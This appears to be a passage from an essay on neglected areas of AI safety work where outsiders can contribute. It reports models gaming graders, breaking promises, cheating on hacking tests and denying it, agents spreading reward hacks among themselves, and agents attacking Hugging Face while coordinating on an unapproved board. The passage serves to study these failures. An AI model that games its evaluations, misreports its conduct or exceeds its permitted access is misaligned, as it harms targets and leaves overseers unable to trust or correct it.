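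A model that rarely cheats in tests may also be doing only what it expects the grader to reward. It would then behave exactly like a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents claiming that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and another copy on invented documents claiming that it rewarded honesty. They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a task only by breaking a promise.

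A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected a grader to reward. These versions had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently.

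If customers complain only about cheating they can see, companies may mostly remove visible cheating. Work on hidden cheating therefore probably has more counterfactual impact than more work on cheating in ordinary use. Companies do not ignore hidden cheating entirely, since OpenAI staff took part in the o3 study.

Teams of agents are another likely gap in companies' safety work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests agents one at a time would miss this. Multi-agent safety was also one of two areas in which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers.

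### What outsiders can add

Inventing new attacks is less neglected than it might seem. Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies employ many of the best attackers and can give them access to unreleased models. An outsider doing similar work may duplicate something a company has done but not published.

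Independent testing is a stronger candidate, because a company's own tests can't replace it. Delaney and colleagues argued that outsiders should develop safety evaluations no matter how much companies spend on them, since a company has a reason to design tests its own models will pass. Paying an outside firm only partly solves this, because the firm may fear losing its customer. Gray Swan, for example, sells private evaluations to developers, although it pays for its public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

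Outsiders have found failures that earlier audits mostly missed. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises and found that 37.1% of the passes under normal instructions involved cheating, such as looking up the answer online. An earlier government audit had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs on a related benchmark. The first figure is a share of passes and the second is a share of logs, but that difference cannot explain most of the gap. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

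Kouremetis also tested strict instructions against cheating, with a warning of automatic failure. These reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system, and four models cheated more. A company that checked only for web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

Outsiders can also investigate accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board.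 Mowshowitz found this report far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which he thought left the most important questions unanswered (*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, 2026).

Public comparisons of model security may change what companies do, as well as inform outsiders. In Gray Swan's November 2026 red-teaming competition, 0.3% of attack attempts on the most resistant model succeeded, compared with 11.4% on the least resistant. Buyers who cannot judge security themselves can use such figures to choose a model, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve. Developers may train for the test, however, so the attacks have to keep changing.

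Disclosure rules could extend this to companies that would rather not be compared. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that publishes its weaknesses may look worse than a rival that doesn't. A law or an industry standard could require every developer to report how many attempts an attack took, whether the attacker could adapt, and how long a fix took. The report would not need to include the attack itself. Companies have little reason to bind themselves to such a rule, so people who draft and argue for it are unlikely to duplicate the companies' work.

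Working on new designs is more of a gamble. CapLite stopped every attack in its tests but failed at most ordinary tasks, and few companies would sell an agent like that today. An outsider can work on such a design for years before it becomes a good product. If it does, companies will probably take over development, and the outsider will only have made it available sooner. That could still be valuable if agents are spreading quickly in the meantime.
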